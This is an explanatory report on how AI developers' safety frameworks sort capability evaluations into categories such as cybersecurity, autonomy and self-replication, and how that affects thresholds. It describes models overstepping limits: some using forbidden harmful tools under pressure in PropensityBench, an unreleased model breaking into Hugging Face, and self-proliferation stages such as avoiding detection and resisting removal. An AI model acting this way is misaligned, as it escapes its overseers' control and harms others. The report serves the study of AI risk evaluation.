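# Classifying borderline tasks in AI capability evaluations, and the effect on safety thresholds

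## How do safety frameworks sort tests into categories, and what depends on the result?

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for abilities that could help someone cause a catastrophe, such as breaking into computer networks or making a biological weapon. The largest developers each publish a safety framework, a document that groups these tests into *capability categories*, such as cybersecurity. For each category, the framework sets a *threshold*, the level of capability at which the company will add stronger safeguards, and describes those safeguards.

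The category a test is placed in often matters little, but it can matter when the test is evidence about more than one ability, as many tests are. A model that spends six hours breaking into a network without help has shown that it can hack and that it can carry out a long plan alone. If the developer counts this result under only one category, the model may appear further from the other category's threshold than it is.

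The best-known company frameworks are OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The European Union also has a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

### From a task to a threshold

An *evaluation task* is a problem given to a model, with a rule for scoring the result. Suppose testers build a simulated company network out of virtual machines, with user accounts, passwords and security software. They give the model a command line on one outlying machine and tell it to copy a file from a protected server. A run succeeds if the model returns the file's contents within fixed limits on time and computing power.

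The testers classify this task as cybersecurity because of a *threat model*, a description of who or what could cause severe harm with a model, and by which steps. OpenAI defines "severe" harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. One of its cyber threat models is roughly that the need for skilled labour and other bottlenecks limit the volume of attacks today, and that a capable model would remove them, letting attackers mount more attacks than defenders can handle. The simulated break-in tests whether the model can do the skilled work.

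The score depends on how testers run the task. OpenAI tries to estimate what a determined attacker could get the model to do, so it uses the most capable settings, the best supporting software available, and a version of the model that rarely refuses on safety grounds. OpenAI still treats the score as a lower bound, since outsiders may find better methods later.

A developer runs many such tasks and needs an *aggregation rule* to turn the results into one finding for the category. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests in advance. These are scores that suggest the model may have reached the real threshold. For the simulated network, the indicative threshold might be success in half of all runs.

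The actual threshold is a verbal description, and whether a model reaches it depends on how the listed conditions combine. Under a *disjunctive rule*, any one condition is enough, so a single strong result can put a model over the threshold. A *conjunctive rule* requires every condition to hold, so a single missing result can keep the model below it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) makes explicit that the company's higher cyber threshold, called Critical, is disjunctive. A model reaches it either by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Within each alternative, however, all the conditions must hold. A model that captures the simulated network only after a tester's hint has therefore demonstrated neither, even if the rest of its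 run was impressive.

A model crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated research if it could replace the company's whole research staff at competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically. The second condition has two requirements, and both must be met. Progress must run at double the expected rate, and automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling.

The simulated attack is also a *borderline task*, one that is evidence about more than one capability category. It tests both hacking skill and what OpenAI calls *long-range autonomy*, the ability to carry out a long sequence of actions, enough to cause severe harm, without human direction. A *dual-use* task, one useful for both good and harm, is not necessarily borderline. Finding a flaw in a program is dual-use because defenders and attackers both want to do it, but a short task of that kind may be evidence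 only about cybersecurity.

*Misclassification* is filing a task under a category that does not match what the task measures, or leaving out one that does. If the simulated attack takes hours of unaided planning and the testers record it only under cybersecurity, they have misclassified it, even though that category is correct. The company may also rely too heavily on the task. If it has no proper test of long-range autonomy and uses the network score instead, the network task becomes a *proxy evaluation*, a test used to judge a capability it was not built to measure.

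### The categories and their thresholds

In brief, the current lists are these. "CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and "R&D" for research and development.

| Framework | Category | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2, April 2025 | Biological and chemical | High: real help for novices in making known threats. Critical: an expert can develop a dangerous new threat, or the model can make a biological one unaided |
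| | Cybersecurity | High: removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. Critical: unaided exploits across many hardened systems, or new attack strategies from a general goal |
| | AI self-improvement | High: like giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer. Critical: fully automated AI research |
| Google, version 3.1, April 2026 | CBRN | Help for actors with low to medium resources that adds severe expected harm; a lower level covers significant harm |
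| | Cyber | Help with high-impact attacks that adds severe expected harm |
| | Harmful manipulation | Large, systematic changes to beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts, adding severe expected harm |
| | Machine learning R&D and misalignment | Lower level: enough stealth and awareness of its situation to undermine control. Higher levels: AI progress speeds up substantially, or the model can automate any Google team improving AI |
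| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | Non-novel chemical and biological weapons | Significant help for people with basic technical training |
| | Novel chemical and biological weapons | Replaces scarce world-class specialists |
| | Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Heavy reliance, wide access, and some capacity for independent action and subterfuge |
| | Automated R&D in key domains | Automates or dramatically accelerates the work of large, top-tier research teams |
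| EU Code of Practice | CBRN; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation | No fixed level; each developer defines its own risk tiers |

OpenAI's list of categories may soon change. The company announced in August 2026 that it would change the framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described a rewrite already under way. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a safety report on two new models dated 17 November, still has the same three categories.

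OpenAI and Google define their categories differently, which matters more for classifying a task than the lengths of their lists. OpenAI defines its categories by what a model can do. Its cybersecurity category covers the ability to help build tools and run operations, for both defence and attack. Google defines its categories by potential harm. Its cyber category covers the risk of models assisting an attack, and a model reaches the threshold when that help adds expected harm at a severe scale. A high score on the simulated network is fairly direct evidence of a skill, but to infer expected harm from it, someone must also estimate who would use the model and how well defenders would cope.

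Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI, meaning a model that acts on aims its developers did not intend, depends on how heavily people rely on the AI system and what it has access to, as well as on what it can do. The same model could cross the threshold inside a major AI company and stay below it in a setting where it has no sensitive access, so testing the model alone cannot show whether it has crossed the threshold. Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattack, so the simulated break-in would have to count, if anywhere, as evidence about whether a model could operate independently and escape notice.

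A category can also be much broader than its tests, so that the results stand in for abilities the tests don't directly measure. Anthropic's "automated R&D in key domains" covers energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself, but for now the company evaluates only AI research. It reasons, sensibly, that AI research probably suits current models best, that it is easier to assess, and that fast progress there could bring on all the other threats. Still, this approach could miss a model that transformed weapons research while remaining mediocre at AI research. OpenAI does something similar on a smaller scale when it uses biological tests as indicators for its combined biological and chemical category.

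One company can even work from two lists of risks. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), to explain how the company's practices align with Californian law and the EU Code. Its list includes harmful manipulation, which the Preparedness Framework does not track. The *Frontier Governance Framework* also allows for differences in how the two documents define catastrophic risk.

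### Who decides

These decisions rarely rest on test scores alone. At OpenAI, staff compile the automated results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of leaders from across the company. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for more evidence, such as testing by outside experts. It considers the soundness of the tests as well as their results in making what OpenAI calls a "holistic judgment". So if a model succeeded in 60 per cent of runs on the simulated network, against a mark of 50, the group might still ask whether the network resembled a real one, or whether the model had seen the solution in training, before deciding.

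The group also has limited power. OpenAI's chief executive, or a designee, appoints its members, makes the final decision, and can decide without the group. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision.

Google lets "the appropriate governance function" accept a risk but does not say who sits on it. Google also says that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis. At Anthropic, in-house experts draft a Risk Report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that competitors' models already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must also approve.

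OpenAI's assessment of its model Astra shows how this process works in a cyber case. On 7 August 2026, after internal tests and expert assessments, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level. Astra then scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, a problem known as contamination, so it built a new set of 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did far better on these than its predecessor and also used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts also tested it on a hardened browser and operating system, where it found unknown flaws and chained them into working attacks. On 1 September OpenAI declared that Astra had crossed the threshold.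 The expert exercises seem to have mattered most, since they came much closer than the perfect benchmark score to what the threshold describes.

Developers can also use judgement to conclude that a model has not crossed a threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI research threshold then in force. Anthropic (2026) admitted that confidently ruling out a crossing required assessments "more subjective than we would like", and published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway.

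The frameworks cover this last step in much more detail than the earlier one, in which tasks are assigned to categories. At OpenAI, a team develops or adopts tests for each capability and the Safety Advisory Group approves the threat models, but the framework has no rule for a task that fits two threat models. Tests may also be sorted within a category. Under cybersecurity, the GPT-6.2 System Card has one heading for evaluations that inform the Critical assessment and another for "additional informational assessments", so a task in the right category can presumably still carry little weight in the decision.

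### What follows from a crossing

At OpenAI, the consequences depend on the category. A model that reaches High in AI self-improvement needs stronger security controls, chiefly to protect it from theft and tampering. A model that reaches High in the biological and chemical category also needs safeguards against misuse before outside release, such as refusals that users cannot easily get around, monitoring, and limits on who has access. A model that reaches High in cybersecurity needs all of these, plus safeguards in case the model is misaligned, before large-scale use inside the company. If a model reaches Critical in any of the three categories, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

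A single model can be rated at different levels in different categories. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 models Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry, but rated only the larger one High in self-improvement.

Companies can take precautions before any formal finding. Between August and November 2025, scores on hacking challenges rose from 27 per cent for one OpenAI model to 76 per cent for a later one. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* reports that the company responded by planning as though each new model could reach High. OpenAI went further with Astra. It paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements and, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), began monitoring all use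 of the model with tools. OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring used roughly a fifth as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

This was not a complete halt, because OpenAI continued some smaller-scale training under tighter controls. It attributes a two-week pause in some of its training to a separate incident, in which another unreleased model broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. It is hard to say how much of the delay the threshold caused. It is also hard to check whether OpenAI followed the rule, because version 2 of the framework sets no standard for safeguards at the Critical level. In that version, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it was still rewriting the document in mid-August, when Astra may already have reached that level. OpenAI released Astra at the Critical level on 3 September, according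 to its *Safety overview* (2026). At first, the company restricted advanced cybersecurity work with the model to a small group of testers.

Google must judge the remaining risk acceptable before releasing a model that has reached one of its critical levels, using a safety case (a written argument that its protections are enough) to support that judgment. Reaching a level does not trigger an automatic halt. For AI research capabilities, the same review applies to high-risk uses inside Google. The company also recommends a level of security for the model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run a stolen copy.

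Anthropic separates what it plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own. For chemical and biological weapons, its own plan includes automated filters on requests and answers, access controls, and protection against theft. Anthropic also promises to delay development in some circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead with a model past the automated research threshold and cannot yet make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk.

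A success on the simulated network attack counts toward a threshold that can restrict release or stop development if OpenAI classifies the test under cybersecurity, but toward no threshold if it classifies the test only under long-range autonomy. OpenAI treats long-range autonomy as a Research Category, a subject for further study, and requires a report on misalignment safeguards only when the model is already High or Critical in one of the three tracked categories. Yet the framework's cybersecurity entry describes one of its gravest risks, a model that gets past OpenAI's own monitoring and containment, as arising "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. That wording was at issue in a 2026 dispute over the model GPT-5.3-Codex.

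## Why do some tasks belong to more than one category?

Safety frameworks categorize the ways a model could cause harm, but the abilities a realistic task requires don't fit neatly into those categories. A task can belong to more than one category for four main reasons. It may require several skills. A skill in one category may be a means to the harm in another. One skill may contribute to several harms. And a result may show what a model tends to do as well as what it can do.

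### Tasks that need several skills

Long cyber operations are the clearest example of tasks that belong to more than one category. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network, and describes it in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The simulation has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control of the network, and AISI estimates that people would need 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

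Completing a hacking task from start to finish is evidence of long-range autonomy as well as hacking skill, because the model must keep track of its progress, choose what to try next and recover from dead ends without help.

A failed run is harder to interpret than a successful one. AISI's second simulated network, Cooling Tower, focuses on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office-computing sections, so its failure did not show that it was bad at attacking industrial systems. A later version of the same model completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

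AISI also uses cyber tasks to measure autonomy in general. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates each model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human expert time, that the model completes with a given reliability. The tasks are all cybersecurity tasks, but AISI says it uses this kind of benchmark because it offers "a measure of AI autonomy". In February 2026 AISI estimated that the horizon at 80 per cent reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Results from METR, a non-profit evaluator, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months for software engineering. The rates may be similar because both sets of tasks partly measure the same ability to work unaided, but general progress in coding could explain the similarity equally well.

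How much autonomy a task requires also depends on the software around the model. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) gives the example of a monitor that tracks background state so the model doesn't have to. Similarly, if the testers' software keeps a plan and a log for the model, success on The Last Ones is still good evidence of hacking skill but weaker evidence of autonomy.

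### Persuasion inside a cyberattack

Many break-ins start with social engineering, the manipulation of people to gain access. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of research on AI agents and security, cites Verizon's 2025 data breach report, which ranked social engineering second among attack patterns, at 17 per cent. The survey also cites research in which nearly 47 per cent of recipients clicked on phishing emails written by AI agents.

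*Engineered Persuasion* (2026) describes a task that belongs to more than one category. The researchers collected details of participants' work and had GPT-4o use them to write simulated spear-phishing messages, which are deceptive messages tailored to one person. The model has to write a convincing pretext, which takes little or no technical hacking skill. But if someone sent such a message in a real attack, the harm would probably be a stolen password or a compromised network.

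The right category therefore depends on the framework. Google has categories for both cyberattack and harmful manipulation, but its manipulation threshold concerns substantial changes in belief and behaviour "over the course of interactions with the model". A single email that gets someone to click hardly fits that description, so the phishing task is mainly evidence about cyberattack capability. A test in which the model spent an hour talking an employee into handing over access would be closer to the border between the two categories. OpenAI does not track manipulation, so either test could count only toward its cybersecurity category.

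Classifying a phishing task under cybersecurity is reasonable, but a cyber score won't show that the same persuasive skill could be useful for fraud or political manipulation. A model that writes excellent phishing messages but can't exploit software flaws may also get a middling cyber score that describes neither ability well.

### Skills that serve several harms

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) contains 979 scenarios in which a model can misuse a dangerous capability. The scenarios cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security and *self-proliferation*, which includes a model copying itself, gathering resources and resisting removal. The paper separates self-proliferation from cybersecurity using two different kinds of list.

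The cybersecurity categories are based on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the techniques that real attackers use. No established list was found for self-proliferation, so those categories were made by analogy with living things, including cuckoos, cancers and "selfish" DNA. The cyber list therefore describes an attacker's methods, while the self-proliferation list mostly describes what the model gains, so one action can easily be on both. For example, privilege escalation (gaining more access rights than a system's owner intended) is a heading in the cyber list and is also part of the definition of resource acquisition under self-proliferation.

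The table below divides a single hypothetical test into stages. In the test, a model tries to copy itself to another machine and keep the copy running. The stages come from five of the seven self-proliferation capabilities that Sehwag and colleagues define. The last column shows which category each result would count toward if the testers scored the stages separately.

| Stage | What success would show | Category it would support |
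|---|---|---|
| Learn about itself and its surroundings | The model can work out what it is and where it is running | Autonomy or misalignment; cybersecurity only if it must probe protected systems |
| Acquire resources | It can obtain computing power and access | Autonomy, plus cybersecurity if it must defeat access controls |
| Copy itself | It can make a working duplicate | Self-replication |
| Avoid detection and interference | It can hide from monitoring or resist it | Cybersecurity and misalignment |
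| Survive removal | It can persist through resets and attempts to delete it | Self-replication and cybersecurity |

Only the copying stage is specific to self-replication. If the task had a single pass-or-fail score under self-replication, a model that defeated the access controls but failed to copy itself would score zero, and the score would not reflect its hacking skill.

Avoiding detection falls under even more categories, with a heading in all four of the benchmark's domains. Together these headings contain 143 scenarios, about one in seven. Avoiding detection probably involves more than one skill, since hiding a chemical purchase and disabling a security log take different knowledge, but both require the model to work out what its overseers can see.

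Sehwag and colleagues did not need to resolve such cases because they chose each scenario's domain and dangerous capability before a language model wrote it. Human reviewers then answered ten questions about each scenario, including whether its workplace made sense for the domain. A news outlet, for instance, suits cybersecurity but not biosecurity. No question covered whether the scenario would fit a second domain equally well.

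Machine-learning engineering raises the same problem for a whole category. Suppose testers ask a model to find out why a training run keeps failing and fix it. Success suggests that the model could speed up AI research, but a misaligned model could use the same knowledge to plant a fault that looked like an ordinary bug. Sabotage would also require the model to conceal what it had done, which the repair task doesn't test. The score is therefore fairly direct evidence of the model's ability to do research, but only partial evidence of its ability to commit sabotage.

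Google calls machine-learning research ability a "substantial cross-cutting risk factor" because it could lead to harm through misalignment, misuse or wider effects on society. Google puts research ability and misalignment in one domain, so it doesn't have to choose between them when classifying the repair task. It must still decide whether the result supports the lower level, which covers stealth, or the higher levels, which cover research.

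Google also warns that someone with unrestricted access to a model at the higher levels could progress to other critical capabilities. In principle, this makes the repair task relevant to biological weapons and cyberattacks too. But that link is too indirect to help classify the task, because by the same logic almost any test of reasoning or tool use would count toward every category.

### Ability and tendency

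Most capability tests are meant to measure what a model can do, but the model's tendencies also affect the score. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that communicates very well but has little tendency to manipulate people. It is less likely to succeed at a persuasion task, and a tester who saw only the score might conclude that it lacked the skill. OpenAI's use of model versions that rarely refuse partly solves this problem.

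Ability and tendency need different mathematics. In a standard model of test performance, the chance of success rises steadily with ability:

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the task's difficulty, a sets how sharply the chance changes, and σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. More ability never hurts. With a tendency, both too much and too little can be harmful, so Romero-Alvarado and colleagues multiply a rising curve by a falling one:

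P(success) ∝ σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ))

Now θ is the strength of the tendency, and l and u are the lower and upper limits of the range that suits the task. The team rescales the result so that the chance of success is 1 in the middle of the range and about one half at each limit. If there is no upper limit, the formula reduces to the ordinary one for ability.

One example offers a choice between a certain $10, a 50 per cent chance of $30 and a 1 per cent chance of $500. On average these are worth $10, $15 and $5. A very cautious model takes the $10 and a reckless one gambles on the $500. Both miss the option worth the most on average, although they may be well able to do the arithmetic.

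The team tested four tendencies on easy questions so that ability would not limit the scores. Tendencies estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on new tasks, and ability and tendency together predicted performance better than either alone. The tendencies were mild, such as risk aversion and a preference for red over blue, so it is unclear how well the method would work for sabotage or deception. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) extends the method to more tendencies and cites the EU Code of Practice as one reason to measure them.

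Sehwag and colleagues study dangerous tendencies directly by giving the model the ability to act on them. Each scenario has a safe tool and a forbidden one, and the model learns that either would complete its task but that the forbidden one would cause harm. The safe tool always returns an error. Up to twelve messages then increase the pressure, for example by shortening a deadline or warning of financial losses. The score is the share of scenarios in which the model uses the forbidden tool at least once.

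The average score across twelve models, most of them now well behind the frontier, rose from 18.6 per cent without pressure to 46.9 per cent under full pressure. OpenAI's o3 had the lowest score under pressure, at 10.5 per cent, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest, at 79.0 per cent. When the researchers gave the forbidden tools harmless-sounding names but kept the warnings, the average reached 64.2 per cent.

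These results are easy to misclassify. The tools are simulated, so a model that calls one for privilege escalation has not shown any hacking skill. The scenario's "cybersecurity" label refers to the harm that the model was willing to risk. The result is evidence about misalignment and should not count when evaluators decide whether the model has crossed a cyber capability threshold.

The benchmark may not completely separate tendency from ability, either. A model must gather information before it can use the safe tool, but the forbidden tool needs no inputs, so a less competent model might choose the forbidden tool because it is easier. The scores correlated only weakly with the models' general ability (about 0.10), which suggests the effect isn't large, though twelve models is a small sample. A more serious limitation is that the safe tool never works, so a model can complete the task only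 by breaking the rule. The score therefore partly measures the model's tendency to persist until a task is finished.

Outside a simulation, one event can be evidence of both ability and tendency. The unreleased OpenAI model's break-in at Hugging Face showed that the model could breach a real company's systems. Whether it also showed a dangerous tendency depends on what the model had been told to do. Under its framework, Google compares a model's capabilities with its thresholds, and for misalignment it then considers the model's tendencies when judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

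### Do longer and more realistic tasks overlap more?

Self-contained tasks mostly fit one category, and whether a task spans several seems to depend more on its realism than its length. In a typical short cyber test, called capture the flag, a model exploits a weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of text. AISI says that even the expert versions "only test specific skills in isolation", so they are easy to classify. Some of AISI's self-contained cyber tasks would take a human expert as long as 12 hours, and these too are mostly about cybersecurity.

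Making a test more like a real attack tends to make it cover more categories. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both models in the title succeeded in every completed run without human help, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI's April tests had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, but it planned to add monitoring and live incident response to later tests. A model that succeeds against active defenders has probably also shown some stealth, which Google counts under misalignment.

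Some evidence suggests that long operations require abilities that their early steps do not. *RangeFactory* (2026) introduces a set of 1,148 simulated networks that vary in size, attack depth and how much information the model is given at the start. The researchers found a substantial gap between models' success at early break-ins and at sustained attacks across several parts of a network.

Accumulated errors could explain much of that gap. A model that succeeds at each step 95 per cent of the time would complete 32 steps in a row only 19 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent per step, it would do so 72 per cent of the time. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, call a related effect "amalgamation". A question that combines ten simple additions is harder than a single addition but requires no more mathematical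 ability.

That calculation assumes that one mistake ends the run. In a simulated network, a model can often notice a mistake and try another route, and this ability is a large part of long-range autonomy. So long tasks do test autonomy, but a low completion rate alone doesn't show that a model lacks it.

Short tasks also mix skills. Zhou and colleagues rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on 18 scales and found that many benchmarks required general abilities, such as reasoning or understanding other people, that their designers had not claimed to measure. The safety frameworks have no thresholds for these abilities, so a short hacking puzzle that requires logic still counts toward only one category. The study therefore shows that nearly all tasks mix skills, but it doesn't establish how often short tasks mix safety categories.

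Testers could avoid many disputes over classification by using only short, single-skill tasks, but they would learn less about real attacks. AISI found that Mythos Preview solved 73 per cent of expert capture-the-flag tasks but completed The Last Ones, a simulated multi-step attack, in only 30 per cent of attempts.

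## How do developers settle which category a contested capability belongs to?

Developers settle most of these questions when they define each category in a framework. OpenAI's documents show the methods most clearly, because it has published three different lists of categories since 2023 and explained several of the changes. Google has also revised its list, sometimes in the opposite direction from OpenAI.

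### Starting from the harm

OpenAI's stated method starts with a possible harm and works back to a test. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company assesses whether a capability could lead to severe harm, then assigns it to a category using set criteria. A *Tracked Category*, the kind with thresholds and required safeguards, must pose a risk that meets five of them:

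- Plausible: there is an identifiable causal path from the capability to a severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: at least one plausible threat model ends in harm on the scale that OpenAI defines as severe.
- Net new: nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or no feasible remedy exists.

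A capability that does not meet these criteria but could still contribute to severe harm may become a *Research Category*. OpenAI uses this label either because it needs more research before it can measure the capability rigorously, or because the capability does no direct harm but could weaken the safeguards that other categories rely on.

Developers design a purpose-built task from a threat model, so its category is set before anyone writes the task. OpenAI's biological tests follow the stages of making a weapon. One stage is acquisition, so the tests check whether a model can order precursor materials online. Buying things online takes little skill in biology, but it counts as a biology task because it is part of the threat model. A model trying to keep itself running would also need to buy things, so the same run could be evidence about autonomy too. The threat model doesn't settle whether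 the task also belongs in other categories.

The method also works less well for borrowed tests, since an outside benchmark may follow a different threat model or none.

### Excluding whatever another category covers

A framework can define a category by excluding capabilities that belong to other categories. OpenAI does this with *autonomous replication and adaptation*, a Research Category. It covers a model's ability to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown, acquire resources and commit illegal acts that together cause severe harm, whether or not it is instructed to. But the model must do all this "without also utilizing capabilities tracked in other Tracked Categories".

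Read literally, the clause excludes any run in which the model relies on hacking, biological or chemical skills, or AI research. The table applies that reading to some ways a model might start copies of itself and keep them running. Each case assumes that the model then causes severe harm, since the definition requires it.

| What the model does | Tracked capability it uses | Still counts as replication? |
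|---|---|---|
| Earns money from freelance work and rents a server | None | Yes |
| Talks an employee into handing over a login | Probably none, since OpenAI no longer tracks persuasion | Probably |
| Breaks into a server through a software flaw | Cybersecurity | No |
| Breaks into a monitoring system to hide its copies | Cybersecurity | No |
| Retrains its copies to make them more capable | AI self-improvement | No |

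This leaves surprisingly little. Many realistic replication tests involve getting past someone's security, and retraining is an obvious way for a model to adapt.

Excluding a run with strong hacking from the replication category may do no harm, because the result can count toward cybersecurity, which has actual thresholds, but excluding one with weak hacking is more of a problem. Suppose a model uses a well-known flaw to enter a neglected server, copies itself there and supports itself through fraud. This break-in is too easy to show a High level in cybersecurity, which requires something like automating attacks on reasonably hardened targets. Read literally, the clause also excludes the run from the replication category because the model did some hacking, so a worrying result would count toward neither category.

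OpenAI may not have meant this. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI policy, says he first took the clause to exclude the use of tracked abilities in replication, but has been assured that this was not the intended meaning. He doesn't say what OpenAI did mean.

The clause has at least two more sensible readings. It might describe what a model can do, so a model would qualify if it *could* replicate and cause severe harm without tracked skills, whatever it did in a given test. Or OpenAI might have wanted only to avoid counting one risk twice, so the clause should exclude tracked capabilities only once they reach High. The second reading seems the most useful and would keep the neglected-server run in the category, but the wording gives no reason to prefer it.

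For now, the ambiguity does not directly affect any safeguards because replication has no threshold, but it could affect whether replication gets one. The only response OpenAI lists for this category is converting it to a Tracked Category, and a literal reading would exclude much of the evidence for doing so.

### Splitting a category, or merging two

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2023) had a single "model autonomy" category. A model reached that category's Critical level by surviving and replicating in the wild with minimal instruction, stealing its own weights despite current security, or carrying out AI research with full autonomy.

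Version 2 divided the category into three. AI self-improvement became a Tracked Category, while long-range autonomy and autonomous replication became Research Categories. OpenAI gave these reasons:

- Self-improvement poses a distinct risk that is plausible, net new and potentially irremediable, namely a rapid acceleration in AI capabilities that would be hard to track.
- The tests for self-improvement differ from the tests for the other two.
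- The threat models for the other two were not yet mature enough for a Tracked Category, though they might qualify later.

Under the 2023 rules, OpenAI could not develop a model further if it remained at Critical after safeguards, so a replication result alone could in principle stop development. Since the split in version 2, the same result has had no fixed consequence. Stealing the weights no longer has its own heading and now seems to fit best under cybersecurity, whose entry mentions models that get past OpenAI's sandboxing and monitoring.

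OpenAI also revised its research threshold, and no single task can now show that a model has reached it. In 2023, the High level described new, open-ended machine-learning work on a production codebase, such as a code change that trains a new model to get better at editing code. A tester could set that task and see whether the model succeeded. The 2025 version describes an effect on the whole company, equivalent to giving every researcher a strong mid-career assistant. Testers have to infer that effect from many results, so each borderline task matters less.

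The difference in tests is the weakest of the three reasons. Two tests can look quite different and still measure the same ability, and a single long machine-learning project tests both research skill and the ability to work unaided. In 2023 OpenAI said that its categories were "not necessarily independent" and that it grouped risks partly for operational efficiency. Efficiency is a good reason to give different teams different tests, but it is not a good reason to count a result toward only one category.

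A more serious reason is that the threat models are immature, and Mowshowitz disputes it. He accepts that the three threats are distinct, but argues that autonomy was advancing quickly and that RepliBench, a replication benchmark published the same week, showed models getting close to autonomous replication. He thinks OpenAI should at least have defined High and Critical levels for these abilities and judged them qualitatively until it had better measurements. A qualitative threshold would be harder to apply consistently, but that doesn't seem a strong reason to have no threshold, since OpenAI already relies on holistic judgement for its Tracked Categories.

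Google has moved toward broader categories. Version 1.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework listed autonomy and machine-learning research as separate domains (Google DeepMind, 2024). The current version has no domain called autonomy, and *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* reports that the April 2026 update merged misalignment with machine-learning research. Merging domains leaves testers with fewer decisions about where a result belongs, but makes it less clear which danger the result concerns.

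### Moving a capability out of the framework

In 2023, OpenAI included persuasion among its tracked risks and set the risk levels by the quality of human persuasion a model could cheaply match. A model reached Medium if its content was about as persuasive as a typical newspaper opinion piece, which OpenAI thought would already help ordinary scammers and spear phishers. It reached High if it could match a "country-wide change agent", someone able to shift opinion across a nation, and Critical if it could persuade almost anyone to act against their natural interest.

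In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework and did not make it a Research Category. It said that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions and that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". It said it would handle them through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. In Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks*, the OpenAI safety researcher Sandhini Agarwal said the framework was for catastrophic risks and was "not the be-all, end-all of safety at OpenAI".

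OpenAI did not specify which criterion persuasion failed. Mowshowitz concluded that it could only be the last one, instantaneous or irremediable harm, and thought this was a mistake. He argued that a very persuasive model could convince people that nothing was wrong, so they might never try to undo the damage. His argument is stronger for a model near the old Critical level than for ordinary propaganda, which opponents can notice and answer.

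OpenAI may also have removed persuasion partly because it is hard to measure. A safety researcher who spoke anonymously to Fortune (2025) defended the change, saying that persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and more amorphous than weapons or cyberattack. Persuasion can also do good. Fortune mentions research from Cornell and MIT in which conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside analysis that is otherwise quite critical, also supports removing persuasion. Its author remained somewhat worried about manipulation and deception, but less about models changing people's views, which had been OpenAI's focus.

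Fortune quoted other critics who raised different objections. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at several research institutes, said that persuasion could be extremely dangerous for children, people who know little about AI, and people living under authoritarian governments. This is partly an objection to the framework's high severity threshold, which excludes harm to individuals unless it happens on an enormous scale. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, asked whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue.

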